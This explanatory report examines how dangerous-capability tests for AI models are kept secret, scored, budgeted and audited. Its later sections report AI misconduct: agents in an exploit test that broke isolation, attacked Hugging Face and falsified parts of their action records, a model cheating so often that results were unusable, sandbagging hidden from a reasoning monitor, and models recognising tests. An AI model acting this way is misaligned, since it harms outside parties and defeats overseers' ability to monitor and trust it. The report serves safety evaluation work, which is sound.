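One reason to keep test items secret, as in prize competitions, is to prevent contamination. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), many public benchmarks have ended up in the text that companies use to train models. In a danger test, contamination makes the model look more dangerous than it is, so the company may impose unnecessary restrictions.

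The other reason for restricting test items is that a good question about making a weapon may itself contain harmful information. Even without the answers, a full set of such questions would show an attacker which steps experts consider difficult. In the ARC Prize, a leaked puzzle harms only the contest.

The two reasons require different protections. Keeping the questions out of training data is enough to prevent contamination, even if anyone can read them, but preventing harm also requires keeping them from most people.

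### A virology test available on request

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is probably the most widely used restricted test in biology. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, and the Center for AI Safety introduced it in 2025. Its 322 questions test whether someone can work out what has gone wrong in a virology experiment. Each describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and gives four to ten statements. An answer earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

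OpenAI reports that 36 virology experts averaged 22.1%. That sounds low for experts, but the marking is harsh. If a question has seven statements and a person judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently, the chance of getting the whole question right is

0.8⁷ = 0.21

At 92% per statement, the chance is 56%, about what the best models now score. On this rough calculation, a fairly modest advantage on each statement makes the score two and a half times as high.

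According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), SecureBio's test leaves out explicitly hazardous material but covers practical knowledge that is hard to find on the web and that an attacker might also need. SecureBio therefore keeps the questions off the internet and shares them on request. Anthropic, as quoted in TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, says the major developers share the test through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Newer developers also use it. Reflection AI, for example, ran a text-only version on its first open-weight model. Experts average 21.1% on that version.

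Developers can run SecureBio's test on their own computers, so SecureBio doesn't need the zero-data-retention agreements that ARC Prize requires from companies. But the developers then hold the questions, as OpenAI did with most of FrontierMath, and outsiders have to trust them not to train on those questions.

TakeOverBench lists a score of 48% for Claude Opus 4.5, more than twice the expert average. In September 2026, Anthropic reported 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI reported 55.78% for Astra. SecureBio ran its own test of a pre-release version of Astra, which scored 57.8%, the highest result SecureBio had seen.

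The test can no longer reliably separate the leading models. A score of 56% on 322 questions has a standard error of about 2.8 points, as large as most of the gaps between their scores. When Anthropic recently updated the software it uses to run the test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%.

A dangerous-capability test has to show whether a model has passed a threshold. On the VCT, Anthropic's threshold is the expert average, and OpenAI's is 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Once every new model passes easily, running the test again adds little, even though scores could still rise well above 58%. SecureBio has since built a second version, on which Astra scored 57.7%, and a separate Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, on which Astra scored 65.9% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 66.5%.

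### Tests that a company writes and marks itself

OpenAI also has questions that it shares with almost nobody. It built one set of 60 multiple-choice questions with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific on tacit knowledge, meaning what people learn by working in a field and rarely write down. OpenAI has never published the set and describes it as uncontaminated.

Astra scored 63.33% on the test, below the expert threshold of 80%. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some questions about dangerous biology, and a refusal does not show that the model lacks the answer. The company therefore also calculates a score that counts each refusal as correct, which for Astra was 90%. The model answered roughly 38 questions correctly, refused 16 and got six wrong. Leaving out the refusals gives 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold.

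Another OpenAI test, TroubleshootingBench, has 156 questions about 52 laboratory procedures. Scientists wrote out procedures they had used themselves, and they had to change several steps in any that came from a publication. They then added realistic mistakes for the model to find. Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% with refusals counted as correct, against a threshold of 36.4%. OpenAI thinks this test and the Gryphon set may be saturated and is considering retiring both.

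Both tests are well protected against leaks, but almost nobody outside OpenAI can check them. The company helped write the questions, chose the threshold, ran the test and decided how to treat refusals. But it does publish the score with and without the adjustment for refusals, so readers can see how much that choice matters.

Anthropic gives outsiders a larger role in some tests. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplies a task in which a model uses laboratory measurements of RNA sequences to predict the results for other sequences and design new ones. Anthropic runs the model and sends its output to Dyno, which scores it by the same rules it uses for people. Dyno has given the task to 57 people since 2018.

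In another Dyno task, the model predicts which altered versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will assemble properly. Dyno keeps the answers. In June 2026, the model could submit its predictions to Dyno's server only once, so it could not improve them after seeing a score. As with the ARC Prize's private set, this rules out adaptive overfitting within the run. Anthropic could still learn from one model's scores before testing the next.

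### Keeping back a fifth of the questions

In 2024, the research organisation FutureHouse released LAB-Bench, a large set of questions about everyday biology research. It published about four fifths of them and kept the rest private. If a model does much better on the published questions than on the private ones, its training data probably contained the published ones. ARC Prize compares public and semi-private scores for a similar reason. The check is simplest when the organiser chooses the private questions at random, since both parts should then be about equally hard.

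LAB-Bench covers ordinary laboratory skills, such as reading figures and correcting faulty procedures, so publishing it carries little risk. The same skills could help someone make a weapon, and Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 includes LAB-Bench among its biological risk tests. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would give dangerous help, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. By September 2026, Anthropic had dropped LAB-Bench from its biological risk tests.

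Models now score near the maximum or above human level on several parts of LAB-Bench, according to Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) in *LABBench2*. Their successor has more than 1,900 tasks and requires models to write answers instead of choosing from a list. Accuracy is 26 to 46 points lower than on the original, depending on the model and the type of task. They released the dataset to the public, so a model could memorise the questions, but many of the new ones require finding a particular paper, patent or database entry, which should make general knowledge from training less useful.

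OpenAI still uses 108 LAB-Bench questions about faulty procedures, rewritten so that the model has to explain the answer. Astra scored 41.36% on them, below the expert threshold of 54%. This was the only one of OpenAI's four tests for the High level in biology that Astra did not pass, and the only one built from published questions. Contamination would have raised Astra's score, so it does not explain why models pass the other three thresholds.

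### A public substitute for questions nobody can publish

Secret tests make it hard for outside researchers to study ways to reduce the danger, because they have nothing to measure their methods with. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public substitute, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The first version had 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and cost over $200,000, or about $50 a question. A later version has 3,668 questions.

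Li and colleagues wanted a score that would rise and fall with dangerous knowledge without revealing any. They proceeded roughly as follows:

1. Experts described how an attacker might use a language model at each stage of an attack.
2. They wrote questions about knowledge close to the dangerous part, such as research that comes before it, related topics, or single components that are not enough on their own.
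3. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.
4. The team removed sensitive material and anything covered by American export controls.

A model that scores badly on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one that scores well isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. The test is therefore more useful for ruling out danger than for confirming it. It has become less useful for ruling out danger as models have improved, because few leading models still score badly. Astra gets 84.8% on a sample of 400 questions, though it may have memorized some of the answers, since WMDP has been public since 2024.

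Li and colleagues designed the benchmark partly to test unlearning, which means removing selected knowledge from a trained model. OpenAI used it in 2026 to study sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. When told to underperform, Astra lowered its score from 84.8% to 68.9%. When Astra was also told to hide this, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions on which it had underperformed, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. This kind of experiment doesn't need secret questions, because it compares a model's scores under different instructions.

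### Marker strings

Many public tests carry a canary string, a long random code that helps developers keep the tests out of training data. The test's makers put the code in every file, and a developer can then search its training data for the code and delete any document that contains it. *Reasons to care about canary strings* traces the practice to BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests from 2022. Later benchmarks often included the BIG-bench code in their own code, so that even a developer who had never heard of the new test would filter it out.

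The marker also helps outsiders detect contamination. A code of 32 hexadecimal digits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a model that can recite it must have been trained on text containing it. GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro have all reproduced the BIG-bench code, which shows that their developers had not removed every document containing it from the training data. This does not prove that the models trained on the test questions, because people also quote the code when discussing the subject.

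Google searches its training data for the test questions themselves, and has confirmed that it doesn't filter by marker. Its search also catches copies that have lost the marker, but it works only for tests whose questions Google has, so it may miss an obscure benchmark that a marker would have caught. A developer could easily use both methods, since each can catch what the other misses.

A marker is especially useful for a restricted test because the test's makers can give every developer the code without revealing any questions. If developers filtered their training data by matching questions instead, the makers would have to share the material they are trying to protect. The marker is only a backup in case the test leaks. It depends on the developer's cooperation, disappears when somebody retypes a question, and doesn't stop a person from reading the questions.

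Al-Lawati and colleagues want to publish questions in a form that models can answer but cannot learn from during training. If this worked reliably, it would prevent contamination of public tests. People could presumably still read the questions, so hazardous ones would remain unsafe to publish.

### Questions with answers that nobody has published

Evaluators can also prevent contamination by asking about unpublished results. OpenAI's newer biology tests use data from its scientific collaborators' laboratory experiments. The model receives some of the measurements and predicts the rest. Because the experiments were low-risk and already finished, the questions need little protection after the test, although publishing the data would contaminate the test for later models.

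Fresh questions matter even more in cybersecurity, where descriptions of old software flaws are widely available online. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test built from 41 known flaws in one widely used program, but OpenAI believes contamination may have inflated the score. In one case, Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given and instead exploited a different published one from memory.

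OpenAI then built a private version containing only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two flaws that nobody had reported. Memorization may therefore explain some of the perfect score, but not Astra's overall lead.

The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware without planting weaknesses in advance. Some of its challenges require finding an unknown flaw, so they have no answer that could leak. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither solved any in the hardest category. The unsolved challenges can therefore still measure improvement in later models, whereas OpenAI has retired two older cyber tests because models had saturated them.

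METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI agents carry out long tasks on their own, publishes some of its tasks but keeps most private. A task consists of a question, a computer environment and a scoring program, so publishing it would also reveal how METR scores the result.

### Government tests and secure rooms

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has written its own private chemistry and biology tests, which cover general knowledge, experimental design and laboratory technique. A model first beat biology PhD holders on the biology test in 2024. The best models now score far above the experts in biology and nearly as far above them in chemistry. AISI reports the experts' average in biology as 40 to 50% in one place and 38% in another. Because the test is private, readers can't check the data to find out why the figures differ.

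The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Department of Commerce's standards agency. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, CAISI has run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST (2026) says developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. Experts from other government agencies may take part.

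The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. ARC Prize has to send its puzzles to the company, but in a classified facility the government can keep the questions on computers it controls and have the company bring the model there. Officials can then use real weapons secrets that no company could safely store. The company has to trust the government with a model that may be worth billions of dollars and may have few safeguards. The public learns very little from these tests because the questions, the answers and often the scores stay secret.

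Government testers also depend on the time and access that a company allows. Before Astra's release, AISI examined whether the model could evade monitoring, but could not complete its tests of the model working as an agent. AISI also warned that contamination might have inflated its estimate of how well Astra does mathematics without writing out its reasoning.

### Who marks the work

A prize organiser writes, holds and runs its own test. Danger tests divide these jobs in several ways.

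| Test | Who wrote it | Who holds the answers | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Virologists, for SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety | SecureBio and approved users | Developers, sometimes SecureBio |
| OpenAI's 60 tacit-knowledge questions | OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| RNA design task | Dyno | Dyno | Anthropic, with Dyno marking |
| LAB-Bench | FutureHouse | Everyone for four fifths, FutureHouse for the rest | Anyone, for the public part |
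| WMDP | Academics and consultants | Everyone | Anyone |
| Irregular's cyber challenges | Irregular | Irregular, where an answer exists | Irregular |
| AISI's biology and chemistry tests | AISI | AISI | AISI |

Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5 itself. A developer has good reasons to do this, since it can test many versions during training and nobody else knows the model as well. But it also has a commercial interest in finding that its model is safe to sell.

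One SecureBio test measures whether a model could get a dangerous order past DNA suppliers' checks. In June 2026, Anthropic defined high concern as the model evading every screening method for at least one of ten pathogens. In September, the definition required the model to meet all the marking criteria for all ten, with every method. The change may correct an earlier wording mistake, but the new definition is far harder to meet. Anthropic plans to drop the test anyway, because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a laboratory.

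*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of the evaluation of Mythos 5.1, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but objects to how the company reached that conclusion. Anthropic relied heavily on human experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three of them rated the model's help with chemical weapons. One gave the model the lowest possible score for usefulness, while the other two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. Anthropic also disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks, although it had given outside reviewers a similar version of the model to assess other dangers.

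Before release, OpenAI had SecureBio test Astra's biological abilities, including those of a version trained not to refuse. OpenAI publishes the results in its own system card, so it still controls where they appear. This is still stronger than self-assessment, because SecureBio wrote and ran the tests and can object publicly if OpenAI misreports the results.

### When the tested system looks for the answers

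The cheater in a prize contest is usually a person, as in the PetFinder.my case, but an AI agent that can run commands and explore a computer may look for hidden answers without anyone asking it to.

OpenAI found a minor leak in one of its protein tests, in which the model had to decide which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. The model wasn't told that exactly one was correct, but a label in the test software hinted at this, and some interim versions of the model worked it out. Knowing this raises the chance of guessing correctly from about 3% (one of 31 possible combinations) to 20% (one of five proteins). OpenAI has retired the test, partly for this reason.

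Cheating can also make a result impossible to interpret. The biodefence newsletter *Five Things* (2026) quotes METR as saying that it did not consider any of its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol a robust measurement of the model's abilities. The model had cheated so often that METR could not tell what the model could do without cheating.

The most serious known case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them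 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets.

METR concluded that the agents were apparently trying mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, not to steal an answer key. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They looked for a way to make the scoring program accept a false solution, and they believed it would also check how they had obtained their answers, which OpenAI had not implemented.

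Two ordinary weaknesses in the test, faulty tasks and uncertainty about the scoring, thus contributed to a real attack. The faulty tasks left persistent agents with no honest way to succeed, and the uncertainty gave them a reason to investigate the scoring. In the ARC Prize, by contrast, a faulty puzzle lowers every entrant's score by a fraction of a point. Hiding the scoring rules stops people from tailoring a program to them, but it can also lead a sufficiently skilled system to try to obtain them.

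The incident also weakened a common safeguard, in which testers read the record of an agent's actions to check whether it solved a task honestly. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records METR examined.

METR's own access was limited. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the period they could study, which excluded a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and could remove any non-public information from the published account. METR reports that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but received free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigators had over a thousand very long records to read, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

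OpenAI has since isolated its tests more strictly and encrypted its most capable models. Automated monitors now check everything these models do when they use tools, including their written reasoning, and alert staff who can stop the work. A new model must also pass behavioural tests before it is used more widely inside the company.

One of OpenAI's tests places a decoy system where the model can reach it and records whether the model attacks it. Astra rarely attacked the decoy unless instructed to. OpenAI cautions that its behavioural tests cannot establish that the model is reliable, partly because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. A model that recognised the decoy as part of a test might leave it alone and still attack a real system.

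## Which competition rules should dangerous-capability evaluations copy, and which should they reverse?

The most serious error in a prize competition is a score that is too high, because the organiser then pays for an ability the program lacks. ARC Prize Foundation therefore designs its procedure to reduce false positives, meaning high scores that do not reflect real progress. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a score that is too low is the most serious error, because a company may then release, without adequate safeguards, a model that can help with an attack.

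Overestimating the danger has a cost too, since it can keep people from using a model for good purposes, as Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, points out. Suppose a needless precaution costs F, a missed danger costs M, and the evidence leaves a probability p that the model is dangerous. The precaution is worth taking when

p · M > (1 − p) · F, or p > F / (F + M)

If missing a danger is 20 times as bad as taking a needless precaution, the company should take the precaution once the probability of danger passes about 5%, even though evidence that weak would never win a prize.

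Competition rules that make scores more accurate are also useful in dangerous-capability evaluations, but rules that mainly hold scores down, such as compute caps, can do harm there.

### Spending what an attacker could spend

An attacker doesn't have to obey a compute cap and may need only one success. If a model succeeds on 2% of independent tries, its chance of at least one success in k tries is

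1 − (1 − 0.02)ᵏ

If a model has a 2% chance of completing a task on each independent try, it has an 18% chance of completing it at least once in ten tries and an 87% chance in 100. A tester who allowed one try per task would report a 2% success rate, and a reader might conclude that the model is harmless.

A hundred tries at a task can be cheap. In early 2026, AISI and Irregular gave models far larger budgets than usual on their private cyber tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so 100 tries would cost about $1,000 at the average price. Some of Irregular's harder challenges cost nearly $100 a run, so 100 tries would cost up to $10,000, the amount ARC Prize Foundation allows for a single test.

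The 87% is only useful to an attacker who can tell which try succeeded. In a cyberattack this is usually obvious, because the attacker either gets into the system or doesn't. In biology, checking one suggestion may take weeks of laboratory work. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that making many parallel attempts helped ten leading models less than it could have, because they were poor at picking out their own correct answers. A biology test should therefore allow about as many tries as an attacker could check.

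### How far scores rise with the budget

AISI has since measured this effect in several fields. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with five runs per task. They let the models keep submitting new answers, and they summarised conversations that grew too long. AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds estimates of time horizons. A model's 80% horizon is the length of task it completes four times out of five, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

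| Test | Smaller budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber tasks, best models | 2.5 million | 50 million | Horizon rises from about 2 to 14 hours |
| AISI's cyber tasks, one recent model | 2.5 million | 50 million | Horizon rises from about 40 minutes to 4 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 points |
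| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 points |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were probably small because testers already allow large budgets there. That explanation doesn't fit HealthBench, where even a budget hundreds of times larger made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is an average over six models on only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

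Larger token budgets improved results most consistently on cyber tasks. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on AISI's set of 71 tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. In the earlier work with Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. AISI found this pattern in 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a serious attack is likely to be a long task.

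One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. In an earlier trial on this network and a simulated industrial plant, AISI reported that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the person running the model.

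A cap can also hide how fast dangerous capabilities are growing. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, based on tests with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper when the limit was 50 million tokens.

AISI notes that METR's results suggest the gains at very high budgets may not extend to all software tasks. Newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of individual tasks, so a tester shouldn't assume the latest model is the most dangerous at everything.

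### When is a budget large enough?

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of scores against budgets. The high end shows what a well-funded group could do, and the low end shows how many people could afford to do it. To see whether a curve has levelled off, they compare the score y at the full budget B with the score at half of it:

g = ( y(B) − y(B/2) ) / log₁₀ 2

The result, g, is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 60% with 25 million tokens and 63% with 50 million, g is about 10, so the test stopped too early. They treat a value below 1 as a sign that the curve has nearly flattened.

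A tester must also decide whether to use the tokens on one long run or many short ones. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The same 50 million tokens would cover 25 short runs. If each run had an independent 5% chance of solving any given task, at least one would solve it 72% of the time, compared with 30% for the single long run. But if the model always solves the same 5% of tasks and never solves the others, the extra runs would add nothing. An average score can't distinguish these cases, so the tester needs to repeat each task and record its results separately.

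Agents can switch between continuing a run and starting a new one. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured agents with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and compared the gains from each approach. Once a new attempt adds more than continuing does, the remaining budget should go to new attempts.

Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when runs are too short to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when failing runs continue too long. The lowest point is a reasonable estimate of what an efficient attacker would pay. A danger test should still use a larger budget than that point implies, because a determined attacker might pay more for a task that short runs never solve.

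Testing is more expensive than attacking because the tester has to cover every task. At $10 a run, 100 tries at each of AISI's 71 cyber tasks would cost about $71,000 per model. A sensible way to save money would be to try every task a few times with a large budget and reserve the 100 tries for tasks that could change the decision.

### Keeping a capped score for comparison

A cap is still useful for tracking progress. AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new results with old ones. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* quotes AISI as saying that, without the cap, success rates are too high for it to calculate time horizons. The existing tasks are too easy for the best models at full budget, so adding longer tasks would be better than keeping the cap permanently.

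*CT0* (2026), a report on an AI model for cybersecurity, accepts scores from tests with generous limits as upper bounds for decisions about risk. It objects to comparing them with scores from a single attempt on a fixed budget, especially when the tester doesn't disclose the number of tokens, turns and tries. A tester can avoid this problem by publishing both scores and the limits used for each.

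The tester can calculate the capped score without another run by recording how much each run had spent when it succeeded, then counting only the successes that came within the smaller budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used this method on Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, where scores rose with spending. On a test of defensive work, extra spending brought no meaningful improvement in at least one run. The method can't show what would happen with a budget above the original limit. DeepSeek V4 Pro appeared to gain almost nothing on Cybench from a larger budget, but its original run had a low limit, so there was little extra spending to examine.

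### A plain harness and a strong one

An attacker can also choose the software around the model. Contest organisers have good reasons to give every model the same plain harness, but this can hide ability. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by changing how the harness handled memory. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the lower score could have led to the wrong decision.

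The best approach is to report results from the plain harness for comparison and from the strongest known setup for the decision. McFadyen and colleagues used only simple, general methods, and they describe their results as a lower bound on what a model can do. An attacker who builds tools for one kind of target might do better.

Searching for the strongest setup can inflate the score through luck, which contest rules try to prevent. If a tester tries ten equally good harnesses on the same 120 tasks, the best score could be about 6 points too high by chance. Evaluations can fix this as contests do, by letting the tester try as many setups as necessary on practice tasks, freeze the best one, and run it on the hidden tasks. The model then benefits from the search without lucky picks raising its score. The final run can still include 100 tries at each task, because scoring only once limits how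 often the tester revises the setup and need not limit what the model does during the test.

People who want a high score should search for setups that make a model more dangerous. A company hoping to release the model has little reason to keep looking, whereas an outside team could earn a bonus for each hidden task its setup solves. This would use a prize's incentives to find abilities the developer missed.

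### When a developer tests many checkpoints

During training, a developer saves many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and may test dozens of them. Contest entrants choose the highest-scoring one, but a company seeking permission to release a model may prefer the lowest-scoring one, so repeated testing can make the model look less dangerous.

Suppose ten checkpoints would each solve 24% of all possible tasks, and company policy requires extra safeguards at 20%. On a test of 120 tasks, each checkpoint has about a 13% chance of scoring below 20%. If their scores are independent, the chance that at least one falls below 20% is about 75%. Checkpoints of the same model usually fail on similar tasks, so the real chance is lower, but the company could still find a checkpoint that scores below 20% without making the model any safer.

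Scoring only once, at the end, prevents this. The developer would get one set of tasks to use freely during training, as an early warning. An outside evaluator would keep another set and run it once on the version chosen for release. The ARC Prize Foundation tells companies not to use its tests as a development tool, but a ban like that would be unwise here because a developer needs to know during training whether a model is becoming dangerous.

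To deal with repeated final tests, the evaluator would log every run, with its checkpoint, date, budget and harness, and publish the total number of runs. If a company asked for a second final test without changing the model, the higher score would stand. This resembles the Ladder, Blum and Hardt's leaderboard that changes only when an entry clearly beats the record. The higher-score rule should not apply to early-warning tests, because a company that tested often would then get a worse official score than one that rarely tested.

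If the company did change the model, for instance by removing some of its knowledge of viruses, it would need a new test on fresh tasks, because it might have removed only the knowledge that the old tasks covered. A pool of 600 hidden tasks would allow five tests of 120 tasks each. The ARC Prize Foundation replaces its benchmarks roughly once a year, which would be too slow for companies that release several major models a year.

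Comparing public and hidden scores also works, but an unusually low public score matters as much as an unusually high one, because it could mean that somebody trained the model to fail tasks they expected the evaluator to use. With 120 tasks in each set and a true success rate of 50%, the two scores must differ by about 13 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

Another useful contest rule is to fix the scoring in advance. The evaluator could publish the threshold, the budget and how it will treat refusals before the final run. Anthropic changed its definition of high concern in its DNA-screening test, which made the June and September results hard to compare.

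### What no successes can rule out

Danger tests are often small, and sometimes the model fails every time. The ordinary standard error is then zero, so a better method is to ask which success rates would make such a result surprising. If n tries all fail, the highest rate p still compatible with that at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 120 tries, p is about 2.5%. A quick approximation is 3/n. An attacker could then make many more tries than the tester did:

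| Tries without a success | Highest compatible success rate | Chance of a success in 100 further tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 120 | 2.5% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

A model could fail 120 times in a row and still be very likely to succeed at least once for an attacker who tries 100 times. Showing that the attacker's chance is below 10% would take nearly 3,000 failed tries, or about $30,000 at $10 each.

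Even these limits hold only if the tries are independent. Ten attempts at each of 12 tasks can provide less evidence than one attempt at each of 120 tasks, because a model that lacks one necessary skill may fail the same task ten times for the same reason. In the worst case, the 120 attempts count as only 12, and the limit rises from 2.5% to 22%. The tasks must also resemble what an attacker would attempt, because even three thousand failures on badly chosen tasks would provide little evidence about the danger.

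### Models that recognise a test or fail on purpose

Models can often recognize a test even when its questions have been kept secret. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell 413 test transcripts from 333 real conversations. Given one of each at random, the weakest models ranked the test transcript as more test-like 76% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each company's newest model was its best at this.

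This experiment measured what models can detect when asked, not how often they think about being tested unprompted or change their behaviour. But in at least one assessment, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a leading model so often said it was being tested that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether the model was misaligned.

A model that recognises a dangerous-capability test might sandbag, or deliberately do badly, to avoid restrictions. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes how a developer could also cause this by accident. Training a model not to refuse may remove open refusals but leave it giving deliberately poor answers, but evaluators often rely on models trained this way, assuming they show everything they can do.

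Researchers have borrowed a blind contest format to test methods for detecting sandbagging. One team prepared some models to underperform, and another had to pick them out from normal ones. Evaluators should have to pass a test like this before they claim they can detect sandbagging.

Anthropic checked for sandbagging in Claude Mythos Preview by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade 1,000 transcripts for signs such as deliberate mistakes. *Sandbagging*, a summary of the method, reports that 597 of the transcripts came from biology tests on a version trained to be helpful even where the ordinary model would refuse. A transcript review can miss a model that fails convincingly and doesn't reveal why in its written reasoning.

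Another approach is to train a model on correct answers and see whether its score jumps. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* describes experiments in which this recovered much of the hidden ability. With a very weak supervisor, however, the share recovered fell from 88% to 36% on mathematics and from 99% to 60% on science. Some models also learned to answer correctly in training but still underperformed afterwards. The method should work best for known threats, where experts can supply the answers, and is least reliable for new threats beyond the experts' knowledge.

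### Should the questions be secret?

Keeping test questions secret limits contamination and misuse. It also makes it harder for a developer to train a model to fail particular questions, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes.

The main objection to private test questions is that outsiders have to take the score on trust. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can properly verify results on private benchmarks such as FrontierMath, and that the owners can give some companies access and not others, as happened with OpenAI. Private questions are also expensive. Humanity's Last Exam, which keeps some of its questions private, needed a $500,000 prize pool. Balunovic and colleagues instead use fresh competition problems and publish their code and the models' answers.

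Open tests can quickly stop being useful. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) lists several tests that MathArena introduced over about a year and has already retired because models had nearly solved them or might have trained on them. One used the 2025 Putnam competition for American undergraduates, whose official jury graded the models' proofs. MathArena can replace retired tests with each year's new competitions, and cyber tests can similarly use newly disclosed software flaws. Tests of biological-weapons design have no annual competition to draw on, and nobody should publish their questions.

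The objection is still right that verification is needed. Readers need some assurance that the questions are sound, that the evaluator used the same questions for every model, and that the company tested the model it released. Publishing the questions would help with the first two but wouldn't settle the third.

### Auditors and sealed questions

The simplest check is to let a trusted outsider see the questions. The ARC Prize Foundation has a panel of three professors who review its scoring, security and publication rules, but they don't review every result. A dangerous-capability evaluation needs closer inspection because more depends on each score.

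An auditor need not read the whole test. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, propose checking a random sample. If at least 5% of a test's questions are bad, the chance that 100 randomly chosen ones all look good is at most

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

If an auditor checks 100 questions and finds them all good, that is strong evidence that at least 95% of the test is sound. To check that many on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions, the auditor would have to see nearly a third of the test.

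A dishonest owner could show the auditor good questions and use different ones in the test. A cryptographic commitment makes this detectable:

1. The owner adds a long random code to each question and answer, and runs the result through a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint.
2. The owner publishes the fingerprints before the test. Nobody can work out the questions from them.
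3. The auditor picks some fingerprints at random, and the owner reveals the matching questions and codes.
4. The auditor recomputes the fingerprints. If the owner has changed even one character, they won't match.

The owner must also prove that the evaluation used the sealed questions. Rajore and colleagues explain how to do this, but their timings cover only the evaluation, not the audit.

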